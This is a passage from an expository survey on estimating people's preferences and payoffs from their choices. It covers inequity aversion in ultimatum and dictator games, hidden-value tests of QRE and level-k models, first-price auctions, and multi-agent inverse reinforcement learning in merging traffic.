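| €4.50 | 93% | €5.12 | 54% | €2.99 | 39.3% |
| €5.50 | 91% | €4.10 | 59% | €2.65 | 53.1% |

Like the participants in Heinemann and colleagues' experiment, proposers greatly underestimated how much their options differed. At the true acceptance rates, offering €5.50 instead of €4.50 costs a proposer about €1, which would mean that the many people who did it hated being even slightly ahead. At the rates proposers believed, it costs only 34 cents, so a milder dislike would explain the choice. Low offers earn so little at the true rates that greed alone would explain why people avoided them. But proposers believed €3 would earn almost as much as €4.50, so those who avoided it must have disliked being far ahead.

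The estimates changed accordingly, and the *Supplement to “Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population”* (2008) reports both sets. For proposers, assuming correct expectations raised the average linear dislike of being behind from 0.30 to 0.64 and of being ahead from 1.31 to 3.12. The squared term for being ahead fell from 0.22 to an imprecisely estimated −2.33. Combined, the two terms for being ahead imply that a €1 lead bothered the average proposer as much as losing €2.90 rather than €1.30, but a €10 lead as much as losing €7.90 rather than €15.40. The reference group's estimated errors also more than tripled.

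The estimation did not use the dictators' choices, so they could serve as a test. Every Q is set to 1 because a dictator's gift is certain to go through.

| Dictators who gave | Actual | Predicted from stated beliefs | Predicted from correct expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3% | 6.9% | 67.1% |
| €4.50 | 51.1% | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| €5.50 | 25.0% | 31.1% | 28.5% |

A model that assumed proposers had correct expectations fitted the overall pattern of ultimatum offers about as well as one that used their stated beliefs, but it predicted dictators' choices badly. An analyst with only ultimatum data would have had little sign of this problem.

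The version with stated beliefs also suggests that people make similar offers for different reasons. In Bellemare and colleagues' simulations of men without jobs, young, highly educated men made near-equal offers in the ultimatum game but the most selfish offers as dictators, so they seem to have been avoiding refusals. Older, less educated men offered near-equal splits because they disliked inequality. Most laboratory experiments use students, who are closest to the first group, so the results probably understate how much the wider population cares about equality.

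The model still leaves some motives mixed together. A responder who accepts a poor offer may not mind being behind, or may just hate to see money wasted, and Bellemare and colleagues say their design can't separate the two. 45% of responders refused to take the whole €10, which Fehr and Schmidt's formula could explain only with a β above 1, beyond the limit Fehr and Schmidt set. Responders can also refuse an offer because of what the proposer seemed to intend. *Preferences, Intentions, and Expectations* (2007), by the same three economists, separated responders' dislike of unequal outcomes from their reaction to perceived intentions, and found that the balance between the two varied across social groups.

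### Does concern for others carry over to another game?

An estimate of β from one game is much less useful if people have a different β in the next, and there is good reason to worry that they do. Alempaki and colleagues describe concern for others as highly dependent on context, citing a meta-analysis by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, asked people how they saw these two games and found that they saw the same game quite differently, depending partly on which games they had played before.

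Values can shift between roles in the same game. Bellemare and colleagues assigned roles at random, so proposers and responders should have had the same values on average. Yet the estimated linear dislike of being behind was 0.30 for proposers and 1.59 for responders. They also cite an alternating-offer bargaining experiment by Goeree and Holt in which proposers minded being behind more than responders did. People may judge fairness in ways that suit their position, or the model may count anger at a mean offer as dislike of inequality.

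The dictator predictions are the best answer to this objection. Values estimated from ultimatum proposers came close to predicting what another group did in the dictator game. But the two games had the same stakes and options, and the decider had the same role in both. The test also concerned the whole distribution of gifts, so it doesn't show that any one person's β stays the same across games. It supports applying a group's values to a closely similar game in which the decider's role is unchanged.

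For anything further away, the analyst can measure concern for others inside the game of interest, as Alempaki and colleagues did with their payoff rankings. Among people whose rankings showed a dislike of inequality, 54% of choices were best responses when payoffs were measured in money, and 61% were when the rankings were used instead. The switch made no difference for people whose rankings were selfish. The rankings therefore captured a real influence on choices, but didn't account for most of the choices that money had left unexplained.

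### Confusion that looks like kindness

The least a selfish dictator can give is nothing, so any mistake they make looks generous. Suppose a dictator who cares only about money can give any whole number of euros from 0 to 10, and chooses with logit noise at λ = 0.5 per euro. This person gives something 60% of the time, and €1.50 on average. The same problem arises with a free rider in a public goods game, whose only possible mistake is to contribute.

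People who misunderstand the rules can look even kinder. In Cox's earlier experiment, three first players' questionnaire answers showed that they hadn't fully understood the game in which they could get no money back. Cox left them out of the main analysis, along with one person who had taken part before. Including these four raises the average amount sent from $5.81 to $6.14. Even if the repeat participant sent the maximum of $10, the three confused players must have sent at least $9 each on average, so they looked like some of the most generous people in the experiment.

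Contribution schedules don't solve this, because someone who wrongly thinks that matching the others earns the most money will fill in the same rising schedule as a conditional cooperator.

Confusion is a poor explanation for the simplest decisions, however. Blanco and colleagues' second movers knew that the first mover had cooperated. They could take 17 points and leave the other player 7, or choose 14 points each. They had already answered practice questions about the payoffs. 54% gave up the 3 extra points, and the share was almost the same in all three versions of the experiment. Random mistakes would also produce a figure near half, but they would not explain why the students who cooperated as second movers expected so much more cooperation from others.

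Comparing games also helps, if people are equally confused in both. If mistakes add a dollar to what people send in each of the games Cox compares, the extra dollar cancels out when he subtracts one amount from the other, so his estimate of trust is unaffected. His estimate of generosity would still be a dollar too high, because it comes from a single game.

An experimenter can go further by changing the options or the partner. If dictators can take money from the other player as well as give it, a selfish person's careless mistakes are no longer always generous. If participants know that their partners are computers whose earnings go to nobody, anything they still contribute can't come from concern for the partners' payoffs.

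## Testing the estimates against payoffs that are known

A model can fit people's choices well and still give the wrong values. In the joining game, for example, three different values of x fitted the same 73%. To detect such mistakes in an experiment, a researcher can give people known payoffs, record their choices, hide some of the payoffs from the estimation procedure and measure how far its estimates are from the true payoffs.

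### A hidden value in games people play once

Chui and colleagues ran the test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In the main version, 185 participants each played 24 games with three actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 100. Each participant played against the previous participant's choices. Participants earned $4.08 on average for about ten minutes' work.

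The participants saw only the total payoffs. Afterwards, the researchers picked a hidden value, v, and rewrote each payoff as v times a number of units of a good, plus a payment. The estimation procedure used the units and payments but not v. Suppose v is 5 and two outcomes each paid 60. The researchers might rewrite one as 8 units and a payment of 20, and the other as 2 units and a payment of 50. If v were 10, these outcomes would be worth 100 and 70. If people treated the two outcomes alike, v = 5 explains their choices better.

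Because the split came after the experiment, the researchers could reuse the same choices many times. They made 25 random splits for each of five hidden values between 5 and 80. The table shows the average error in the estimated value divided by the true value, so 0.06 means 6%. It also shows how far the models' predictions were from the average earnings in 12 games after the researchers fitted the models to the other 12.

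| Model | Value, v = 5 | Value, v = 20 | Value, v = 80 | Earnings, v = 5 | Earnings, v = 20 | Earnings, v = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 10.41 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 16.81 | 1.75 | 0.30 |
| QRE | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| QRE with some random players | 8.27 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 12.96 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, random level 0 | 1.93 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 5.86 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
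| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, payoff-sensitive level 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| QRE with some payoff-sensitive level-0 players | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Payoff-sensitive level 0 only | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The payoff-sensitive level-0 players follow noisy versions of four simple rules: aim for the highest payoff, the safest payoff, the fairest split or the largest joint total. The hierarchy that included these players had the smallest errors, or tied for the smallest, at all five hidden values, while Nash equilibrium always had the largest.

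The size of the Nash errors is harder to interpret, because they fall steeply as v rises although the task should be equally hard at every value. The researchers used fewer units when v was higher, so that v times the number of units always covered the same range. For example, 8 units at v = 5 correspond to half a unit at v = 80, and doubling v adds 40 points to the payoff in both cases. The relative errors should therefore be similar in every column, as they are for plain QRE and for the models with payoff-sensitive players.

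The most likely cause is the computer search. A starting point of 50, for example, would be ten times too high for a good worth 5 but not far off for one worth 80. QRE with random players supports this explanation. It includes plain QRE as the special case with no random players, and the two models had the same error at v = 80, but at v = 5 the errors were 8.27 and 0.14. The figure of 10.41 therefore probably overstates the harm done by assuming equilibrium, and the ranking of the models is more reliable.

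Chui and colleagues also counted how often each model's estimate was within 10% of the hidden value. The figure was 12% for Nash equilibrium, 50% for plain QRE and 84% for the best hierarchy. Adding payoff-sensitive level-0 players to the Nash model raised its figure to 69%. They conclude that modelling these players well matters more than choosing the right model of strategic reasoning. This fits the joining game, where the choices of random level-0 players gave no information about x. Some strategic reasoning is still needed, because the model with only level-0 players was within 10% just 45% of the time. Its predictions of earnings were also much worse than its estimates of value, because it described behaviour less well.

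As with Chui and colleagues' QRE estimates, the estimated share of level-0 players was less stable than the estimated value. When they fitted the best hierarchy to a larger sample, the share ranged from about 61% to 75% depending on which value was hidden, even though the choices were the same each time.

When the researchers left out the payments, which fix the scale, the best hierarchy gave an estimate of about 54 for a good worth 5, but its wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.6 to 107, showed how uncertain that estimate was. The QRE estimates without payments were more misleading. For a good worth 20, QRE gave 2.05, and an analyst who saw only the narrow interval, from 1.93 to 2.17, would not have known that the estimate was about ten times too low.

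The test was easier than most real problems in some ways. Everyone had the same value for the good, and participants never had to work out what a unit was worth to them. Random splits also give the analyst many independent comparisons between units and money, which a real market may not. The 125 splits all reused the same people's choices, but three further versions of the experiment, with 663 other participants, led to the same conclusions. All the participants were online workers playing quickly for small sums, and people with more at stake might rely less on simple rules.

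### A hidden payoff after 200 rounds

Chui and colleagues' participants saw each game only once. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* describes a similar test on people with plenty of practice, using data that Selten and Chmura published in 2008. The data cover 12 games, each with two players who choose between two actions. In each of 108 sessions, four row players and four column players played one game for 200 rounds. The games had no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action, so a predictable player would lose out.

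Noti hid one of a game's eight payoffs at a time and used each method to estimate it from the other seven and from how often people chose each action. The methods are easiest to compare in the joining game. Suppose that over many rounds the partner joins 80% of the time and the player joins 73% of the time, whatever the partner does in that round.

In an equilibrium where a player mixes two actions, both must have the same expected payoff, or the player would always take the better one. This requires 0.8x = 6, so x = 7.5. The calculation doesn't use the player's own choices, so someone who joined in 20% of the rounds would get the same estimate as someone who joined in 90%. QRE does use those choices, and with λ = 0.5 it gives x = 10.

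Quantal regret, which Nisan and Noti introduced in 2017, starts from a different idea. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned per round by always taking whichever single action turned out best. If a_t and b_t are what the player and the partner did in round t, and there were T rounds, the regret for a candidate value x is:

$$R(x)=\frac{1}{T}\left[\max_a\sum_t u(a,b_t;x)-\sum_t u(a_t,b_t;x)\right]$$

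If x = 10, always joining would have earned 8 per round. The player missed out on 2 in the 27% of rounds when they took the safe 6, so the regret is 0.54. If x = 5, the safe option would have been better by 2, and the player gave this up in 73% of rounds, so the regret is 1.46. The method assumes that people are more likely to behave in ways that leave them with little regret, so 10 is a more plausible value than 5. The estimate is an average of all candidate values, with less weight on those that imply more regret:

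$$\hat{x}=\frac{\sum_x x\,e^{-\rho R(x)}}{\sum_x e^{-\rho R(x)}}$$

Here ρ measures how strongly people avoid regret. With Noti's settings (ρ = 3 and candidate values from 0 to 22), the estimate in this example is about 8.5. The analyst doesn't need to assume equilibrium or know what the player believed.

Two other methods attribute varied choices to limited memory. In an action-sampling equilibrium, players recall a few of their opponents' past moves and best respond to those. If a player recalls 12 moves and x = 8.5, joining looks better when at least nine of the 12 were joins. With a partner who joins 80% of the time, this happens in 79% of samples. Any x between 8 and 9 gives the same 79%, so Noti's method takes the midpoint of such a range. In a payoff-sampling equilibrium, players recall some of their results from each action and choose the action with the higher total.

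The last method, impulse-balance equilibrium, assumes that players feel a pull towards the other action whenever it would have paid more, with losses counting double. In equilibrium the pulls in the two directions are equal.

The table shows the errors in units of payoff. Payoffs in these games ran from 0 to 22.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Average error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
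|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81.1% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85.4% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85.0% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82.1% |
| QRE | 2.82 | 2.25 | 82.5% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 68.9% |

Nash equilibrium performed worst on every measure, even after 200 rounds of practice. Quantal regret had the lowest root mean squared error, but its lead was statistically significant over only one of the four behavioural methods, impulse balance. It also had fewer estimates within 3 of the true value than any of the four.

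The rankings differ because the root mean squared error squares each error before averaging, so a few large misses can outweigh many small ones. Suppose one method has errors of 1, 1, 1 and 7, and another is wrong by 3.2 every time. The second has the lower root mean squared error, 3.2 against 3.6, but it is never within 3 of the truth, while the first is within 3 three times out of four. Quantal regret tends towards the second pattern. Its estimate is an average of many candidate values, so it is seldom extreme, and under the method's own assumptions this average minimises expected squared error. Quantal regret is therefore the better choice for an analyst who most needs to avoid large mistakes, while one who needs to be close most of the time might choose action sampling.

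Noti's comparison also somewhat favoured QRE and the sampling methods. Their settings, such as λ = 1.05 for QRE and 12 recalled moves for action sampling, came from fitting the same games with all the payoffs known. A real analyst would not know all the payoffs. Quantal regret used a rule of thumb for ρ, and it kept its advantage in root mean squared error when Noti instead estimated ρ for each game from the other 11.

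### Assigned values in auctions

Economists often estimate values from auctions, where a bid reflects both what the object is worth to the bidder and what the bidder expects rivals to offer. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one bid in secret, and the highest bidder wins and pays that amount. A higher bid is more likely to win but leaves less profit. If there are N similar bidders who are in equilibrium and don't mind risk, an analyst can work back from a bid b to the bidder's value v:

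$$v=b+\frac{G(b)}{(N-1)\,g(b)}$$

G(b) is the share of bids below b, and g(b) is the density of bids at b, or how tightly bids cluster there. The last term is the profit the bidder would make by winning.

Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, tested this formula on data from an experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin. Eighteen MBA students at the University of Houston, in groups of six, received random values between $0 and $30 in each of 28 auctions. The winner earned the difference between their value and their bid. For each value, the students made one bid to be used if there were three bidders and another if there were six. After every auction, they saw everyone's bids and values.

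In equilibrium, they should have bid two thirds of their value against two rivals and five sixths against five. They bid more, especially in the smaller auctions. Because bids were roughly proportional to value, and all values were equally likely, G(b)/g(b) is close to b. The formula then gives 1.5 times the bid with three bidders and 1.2 times the bid with six, which leads to these approximate results:

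| | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium bid as a share of value | 67% | 83% |
| Average actual bid as a share of value | 81% | 87% |
| Estimated value, no risk aversion | 22% too high | 4% too high |
| Estimated value, moderate risk aversion | 2% too high | 4% too low |

Bajari and Hortaçsu's estimates followed this pattern. With three bidders, the formula put many estimated values between $30 and $40, although no true value was above $30. A statistical test rejected the estimated distribution with three bidders but not with six.

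Risk aversion would explain the high bids, because a cautious bidder gives up some profit for a better chance of winning. If a profit of y dollars is worth y^θ to the bidder, the analyst multiplies the last term of the formula by θ. The last row of the table uses θ = 0.5, a typical figure from earlier experiments.

Estimating θ from the bids was much harder. In two of the three groups, most of the estimates were negative, which would mean that people bid more than the object was worth to them. Bajari and Hortaçsu therefore had to assume θ = 0.5. They slightly preferred a model without risk aversion, in which each bidder has a different bidding pattern and everyone takes this into account. In the published version, Bajari and Hortaçsu (2005) instead concluded that the risk-aversion model gives reasonable estimates of bidders' values.

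Chernomaz and Yoshimoto (2014), in *Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?*, also found that ignoring risk aversion makes estimated values too high. Their data came from students at Ohio State University who bid in groups of three. Two of the three then bid as a pair against the third, using the higher of their two values. Most of the values therefore stayed the same while the competition changed, which helped to separate attitudes to risk from values. Once the model allowed for risk aversion, the estimated and true values were not significantly different. But the sample was fairly small, so the test could have missed moderate errors.

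Assuming that bidders are risk-averse may correct the estimates even if risk aversion isn't why they bid high. Using the true values, Bajari and Hortaçsu found that most of the Houston students looked less averse to risk with six bidders than with three, although each student made both bids at the same time. Some may have bid high because they enjoyed winning. An analyst who wants only the values can perhaps ignore why people bid high, but one who wants to predict bids under new rules can't, because a person who enjoys winning will respond differently from one who fears losing money.

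QRE did well in Chui and colleagues' games but badly here. It estimated that values ranged from $2 to $38 with three bidders and from $8 to $31 with six, when they really ranged from $0 to $30. The errors come from bids that almost never win. With six bidders, someone whose value is $1 has an expected payoff of almost zero from any bid up to $10, so QRE's logit noise makes all of these bids about equally likely. But none of the students bid above their value, and those with little chance of winning bid close to it. An analyst who uses QRE therefore needs to check whether a game has many options with nearly the same expected payoff.

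### High bids from shallow reasoning

Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, explain some high bids by what bidders believe about their rivals. They consider two kinds of level-0 bidder. One bids at random within the allowed range, and the other bids what their own information suggests the object is worth. Level-1 bidders respond to one of these two kinds.

This can't explain the Houston bids. When all values are equally likely, a level-1 bidder who expects random bids makes the same bids as in equilibrium. The bids differ when low values are more common than high ones. Suppose two bidders have values between $0 and $30, with F(v) = √(v/30) as the share of values below v, so half of all values are below $7.50. In equilibrium, each bidder bids a third of their value, because the rival is probably bidding very little. A level-1 bidder who thinks the rival is equally likely to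 bid anything from $0 to $30 bids half of their value.

If everyone is level 1, an analyst who assumes equilibrium will estimate every value at three times the bid, which is 50% too high. Risk aversion could seem to explain the same bids, since the formula gives exactly the right values when θ = 0.5. But the analyst needs to know which explanation is right to predict how bidders would respond to information about how low their rivals' bids usually are. Level-1 bidders would bid less, while risk-averse bidders who already knew this would not.

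Shallow reasoning can also cause the winner's curse. When an object such as an oilfield is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its worth, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. A level-1 bidder who expects random bids sees no connection between rivals' bids and their estimates, so she doesn't consider that winning suggests her own estimate was too high, and she often pays too much. An analyst who assumes equilibrium could mistake this oversight for a more optimistic estimate of the oilfield.

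Crawford and Iriberri took the true values as known and asked whether level-k could explain the bids, rather than hiding the values and trying to recover them. Their results make level-k a plausible model for auctions, but don't show how accurately it would estimate values.

### When equilibrium is good enough

The equilibrium assumption matters least when the estimate hardly depends on it. In the Houston auctions, the formula estimated a bidder's value by adding half of the bid when there were three bidders, but only a fifth when there were six, so a mistake about how people reason could distort the estimate less with six. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people who know what the object is worth to them do best by bidding exactly that, whatever they expect others to do. Level-1 and equilibrium bidders then make the same bids, and an analyst can infer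 values without knowing anyone's beliefs. When analysts can choose the rules, choosing ones like these is a better solution than choosing between models of how people reason.

Practice also helps, as it does in other games, but Crawford and Iriberri point out that some real auctions have few precedents. Noti's results show that practice isn't always enough. After 200 rounds, estimates based on Nash equilibrium were within 3 of the true hidden payoff only 69% of the time, compared with at least 81% for every other method.

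Inferred values can be wrong even when people earn almost as much as they would in equilibrium. In auctions with three bidders, the Houston students lost an average of only 36 cents per auction in expected earnings by departing from equilibrium, yet the values inferred from their bids were about a fifth too high. When a wide range of bids earns nearly the same amount, people have little reason to find the best one, but the formula treats every bid as if it were the best one.

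In *Estimating dynamic games of oligopolistic competition*, Salz and Vespa tested a model of firms that compete over many periods by checking its predictions rather than the values it estimated. They estimated the equilibrium model from laboratory play, used it to predict behaviour under new conditions, and then ran those conditions as separate treatments. Collusion between players, which the model ignored, caused only modest errors, but inertia could cause large ones. Because an equilibrium model doesn't account for habit, when a player keeps repeating an old choice, the analyst may conclude that it still pays best.

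## Learning reward functions from people who interact over time

Many choices change the situation a person faces next. A driver who speeds up now will have a different gap to merge into two seconds later, so we can infer little about what the driver wants from a single action. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses whole sequences of behaviour to estimate a reward function, which specifies how much a person values each action in each situation.

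### One person

IRL describes the world as a set of states, such as the positions and speeds of the cars on a road. In state s, a person takes action a, gets a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value V of the state it leads to:

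$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s') \qquad V(s)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\sum_a e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}$$

$$P(a|s)=\frac{e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda Q(s,b)}}$$

The last line is the usual logit formula, with Q in place of the expected payoff. When λ is large, V is close to the highest Q.

The analyst usually writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and searches for the weights that make the observed behaviour most probable. In a common version, maximum entropy IRL, each step of the search compares the total of each feature in the data with the total the model predicts. If real drivers drive faster than the model predicts, the search raises the weight on speed.

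Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists have used almost the same model since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Economists attribute the randomness in people's choices to tastes and circumstances that the analyst can't see, while IRL researchers usually treat it as error or as deliberate variety. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16% to 24%.

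A route planner can ignore one traveller's effect on traffic because it has very little effect, but two drivers who want the same gap have to consider how their actions affect each other.

### Several people

When several people interact, the next state depends on what all of them do. Person i's belief, B_i, now gives the probability of every action the others might take in every state, and the value of an action becomes:

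$$Q_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}B_i(a_{-i}|s)\left[r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})+\gamma V_i(s')\right]$$

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the others' actions. The belief was a single number in the joining game, but here it is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The others' policies depend on their own rewards and on what they expect person i to do, so the analyst can't estimate one person's reward without assuming something about everybody else.

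People also choose actions for their later benefits. Suppose the joining game lasts two rounds, x is 10, and a player gives the partner a 50% chance of joining (B = 0.5). Joining in the first round has an expected payoff of 5, which is less than the safe 6. But the player thinks joining now will raise the partner's chance of joining in the second round to 80%, which would make joining in that round worth 8. With γ = 0.9, joining in both rounds is worth 5 + 0.9 × 8 = 12.2, and taking the safe option in both is worth 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4, so the player joins. An analyst who knew B but ignored the second round would wrongly conclude that x is above 12.

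### What the methods assume about other people

The earliest of the main methods, from Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell's *Computational Rationalization* (2011), predicts behaviour without determining the rewards. It considers simple changes of plan, such as "take the safe option whenever you would have joined", and requires that, whatever the rewards are, players could gain no more from such changes under the predicted behaviour than under the observed behaviour. This can be checked without knowing the rewards, because Waugh and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to a set of constraints that depend only on observed behaviour. If the observed behaviour is a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by disobeying a shared signal such as a traffic light, the predicted behaviour is one too.

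The method needs little data. A bound in the 2013 version of *Computational Rationalization* implies that about 220 observations are enough to estimate the gains from two possible changes of plan to within a tenth of their range, with 95% confidence, and that about 450 observations are enough for 200 changes of plan.

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, look for the payoffs themselves and assume that people are in a Nash equilibrium. If π is the observed play, θ the unknown payoff parameters and d a set of deviations, one for each player, they solve:

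$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{d}\ \sum_i\left[u_i(d_i,\pi_{-i};\theta)-u_i(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

The inner step finds the most that players could gain by deviating, and the outer step looks for parameters that minimise this gain. If both players always join in the joining game, any x of 6 or more reduces the gain to zero, so the method accepts all of these values. Goktas and colleagues aim to find payoffs that explain the behaviour, and they say that recovering the true ones is generally impossible.

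Their simulated markets show how large the difference can be. When only the buyers' budgets were hidden and buyers treated goods as substitutes, the method recovered the true budgets in all 500 markets. When the buyers' tastes were hidden too, it recovered both in only 12%, although the average gain from deviating was just 0.012. When buyers spent fixed shares of their budgets on each good, which made the equilibrium unique, it recovered both in 99.6%. Goktas and colleagues also fitted a model of buyers and sellers to real Spanish electricity prices, and it predicted later prices with half the squared error of a standard forecasting method. Nobody knows those buyers' true values, so this tested only prediction.

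*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) allows for noise in agents' choices. In its equilibrium, agents take turns revising their actions, and each makes a logit choice given the others' current actions. The model predicts the pattern of joint actions that emerges after many turns.

This differs from QRE, even with the same λ. With x = 10 and λ = 0.5, only about 6% of players in the joining game join in QRE. If the players take turns, each joins with probability 88% when their partner is currently joining and 5% otherwise. In the long run, players join 28% of the time, and the two make the same choice 93% of the time. An analyst who saw 28% joining would therefore infer a different x depending on which noisy equilibrium they assumed.

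Yu and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents. According to *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the tasks involved navigation, communication and keeping a rival away from a target, and the method did better than one that only imitates behaviour.

Some newer IRL methods learn directly from recorded changes of state instead of modelling how the world responds to a person's actions. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods implicitly assume people's expectations are correct. When other people cause the changes of state, this means treating their observed play as what the person expected them to do, which fails for level-k players.

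### Rewards and reasoning depth in merging traffic

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, assume that people reason to a limited depth, rather than that they reach equilibrium. They study a car that has to merge into a lane where another car is driving. Each driver's reward is a weighted sum of three features: progress, comfort (based on acceleration) and safety (based on distance from obstacles). The method estimates the weights, ω, together with each driver's level of reasoning.

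The method starts with trial weights for the reward function. A level-0 driver treats the other car as a stationary object and maximises immediate reward. Higher-level drivers respond noisily to the level below, as in the quantal level-k model, but they also consider the later consequences of each action.

The next step is to work out each driver's likely level. All levels start with the same probability. After each action a_t in state s_t, the method updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, where π_k is the policy of a level-k driver and ξ_t is the record of the interaction up to time t:

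$$P(k\mid \xi_t)=\frac{\pi_k(a_t|s_t)\,P(k\mid \xi_{t-1})}{\sum_h \pi_h(a_t|s_t)\,P(h\mid \xi_{t-1})}$$

Suppose that a driver is equally likely to be level 1 or level 2, and that in a certain situation level-1 drivers brake 20% of the time and level-2 drivers 60%. If the driver brakes, the probability that they are level 2 rises from 50% to 75%. If they brake again in a similar situation, it rises to 90%.

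The method then adjusts the weights to increase this sum over all the recorded interactions:

$$\sum_{\xi}\sum_k P(k\mid\xi,\omega)\,\log P(\xi\mid\omega,k)$$

Here k stands for the levels of both drivers. To decide how to adjust the weights, Tian and colleagues calculate the gradient, the slope of this sum with respect to each weight. A higher weight on safety changes what a level-2 driver wants and what that driver expects a level-1 driver to do, so the calculation starts at level 0 and works upwards. It also includes the effect of the weights on the estimated levels. A driver's choice of the best future action can switch abruptly as the weights change, so the method uses a smooth approximation of the maximum. It then moves the weights a small step up the slope and repeats the process until the weights settle.

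This sum differs slightly from the fixed-level likelihood described earlier, which averages over levels before taking the logarithm. It equals that likelihood plus a bonus for weights that make drivers' levels look certain. The bonus is at most the logarithm of the number of levels for each driver in each interaction, so it matters most when interactions are short.

Tian and colleagues used 45 real interactions from a forced-merging scene in the INTERACTION traffic dataset, 30 for fitting and 15 for testing. They compared their method with one that assumed everyone reasons one step ahead and another that treated each driver as a follower who already knows the path the other car will take. The table shows how well each method reproduced the test interactions. The trajectory error is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths.

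| Assumption about the drivers | Trajectory error | Correct decisions to yield or not |
|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred from behaviour | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone reasons one step ahead | 17.38 | 73% |
| Each driver knows the other's path | 24.02 | 60% |

In one test interaction, the one-step model predicted that both drivers would hold back until the merging car was about to run out of road, but this didn't happen. Inferring levels clearly helped here, but the test set was small. If each interaction counts as one decision, the percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 out of 15. Neither rival method assumed equilibrium, so the results don't show that limited-depth models outperform noisy equilibrium models in traffic.

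They also don't show that the weights are right, because nobody knows the drivers' true rewards. According to the learned weights, merging drivers balance all three features, while drivers already in the lane care mostly about progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues find this plausible, since drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to the other driver. But those drivers may care just as much about safety and simply expect the merging car to give way. The model's level-0 driver doesn't account for right of way, so that expectation could show up as a low weight on safety.

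Tian and colleagues also tested the method on simulated agents with known rewards, in the same driving scene and in the video game Pac-Man. The estimated reward weights correlated strongly with the true ones. But these agents followed the model exactly, and Tian and colleagues describe their comparison with rival methods on this simulated data as mainly a sanity check. The model assumes that each driver keeps to one level of reasoning, which real drivers may not do. In the traffic data, drivers sometimes seemed to compete for dominance at the start of an interaction.

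### Adding attitudes to risk

The same three researchers had already combined levels with attitudes to risk. Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, used cumulative prospect theory, in which people value gains less than proportionally and distort probabilities. With distortion parameter κ, a person treats a probability p of the better outcome as:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\kappa}}{\left(p^{\kappa}+(1-p)^{\kappa}\right)^{1/\kappa}}$$

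With κ = 0.5, the value in their simulations, an 80% chance is treated as about 50%. In the joining game, someone who believes their partner has an 80% chance of joining would therefore behave like a level-1 player who believes the chance is 50%. An analyst needs to observe behaviour in several situations to tell a distorted probability from a different belief.

In the simulations, two agents had to leave a room by different doors without colliding. Level-0 agents gave way, so level-1 agents expected others to give way and often collided. Distorting the probabilities made level-1 agents more cautious and more successful. It made pairs that included a level-2 agent less cautious and less successful, because level-2 agents came to overestimate the chance that a level-1 agent would yield. The same attitude to risk can therefore look like caution or recklessness, depending on how far ahead a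 person thinks.

From 100 simulated interactions, the method identified one agent's level correctly 86% of the time and the other's 92% of the time. Its estimated rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.54 for a method that ignored both levels and risk. The agents again followed the model the method assumed, and there were no human participants.

### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

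Even with a correct model of everyone's reasoning, behaviour over time is ambiguous in a way that single choices aren't. Suppose two drivers in a slow lane can move into a fast lane and stay there, but the effort of merging reduces their reward by 2. The first driver gets a reward of 1 for every period in the fast lane. With γ = 0.9, those rewards are worth 9 at the moment of merging. The second driver enjoys merging itself, which gives an immediate reward of 9, but gets nothing from being in the fast lane. Merging is worth 9 − 2 = 7 to both drivers, so they behave identically.

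Now suppose the fast lane ends after one period and everyone has to move back. Merging is then worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 to the first driver, so this driver doesn't merge, but the second still does.

Researchers call this reward shaping. For any function h that assigns a number to each state, the following reward leads to the same behaviour as r:

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')-h(s)$$

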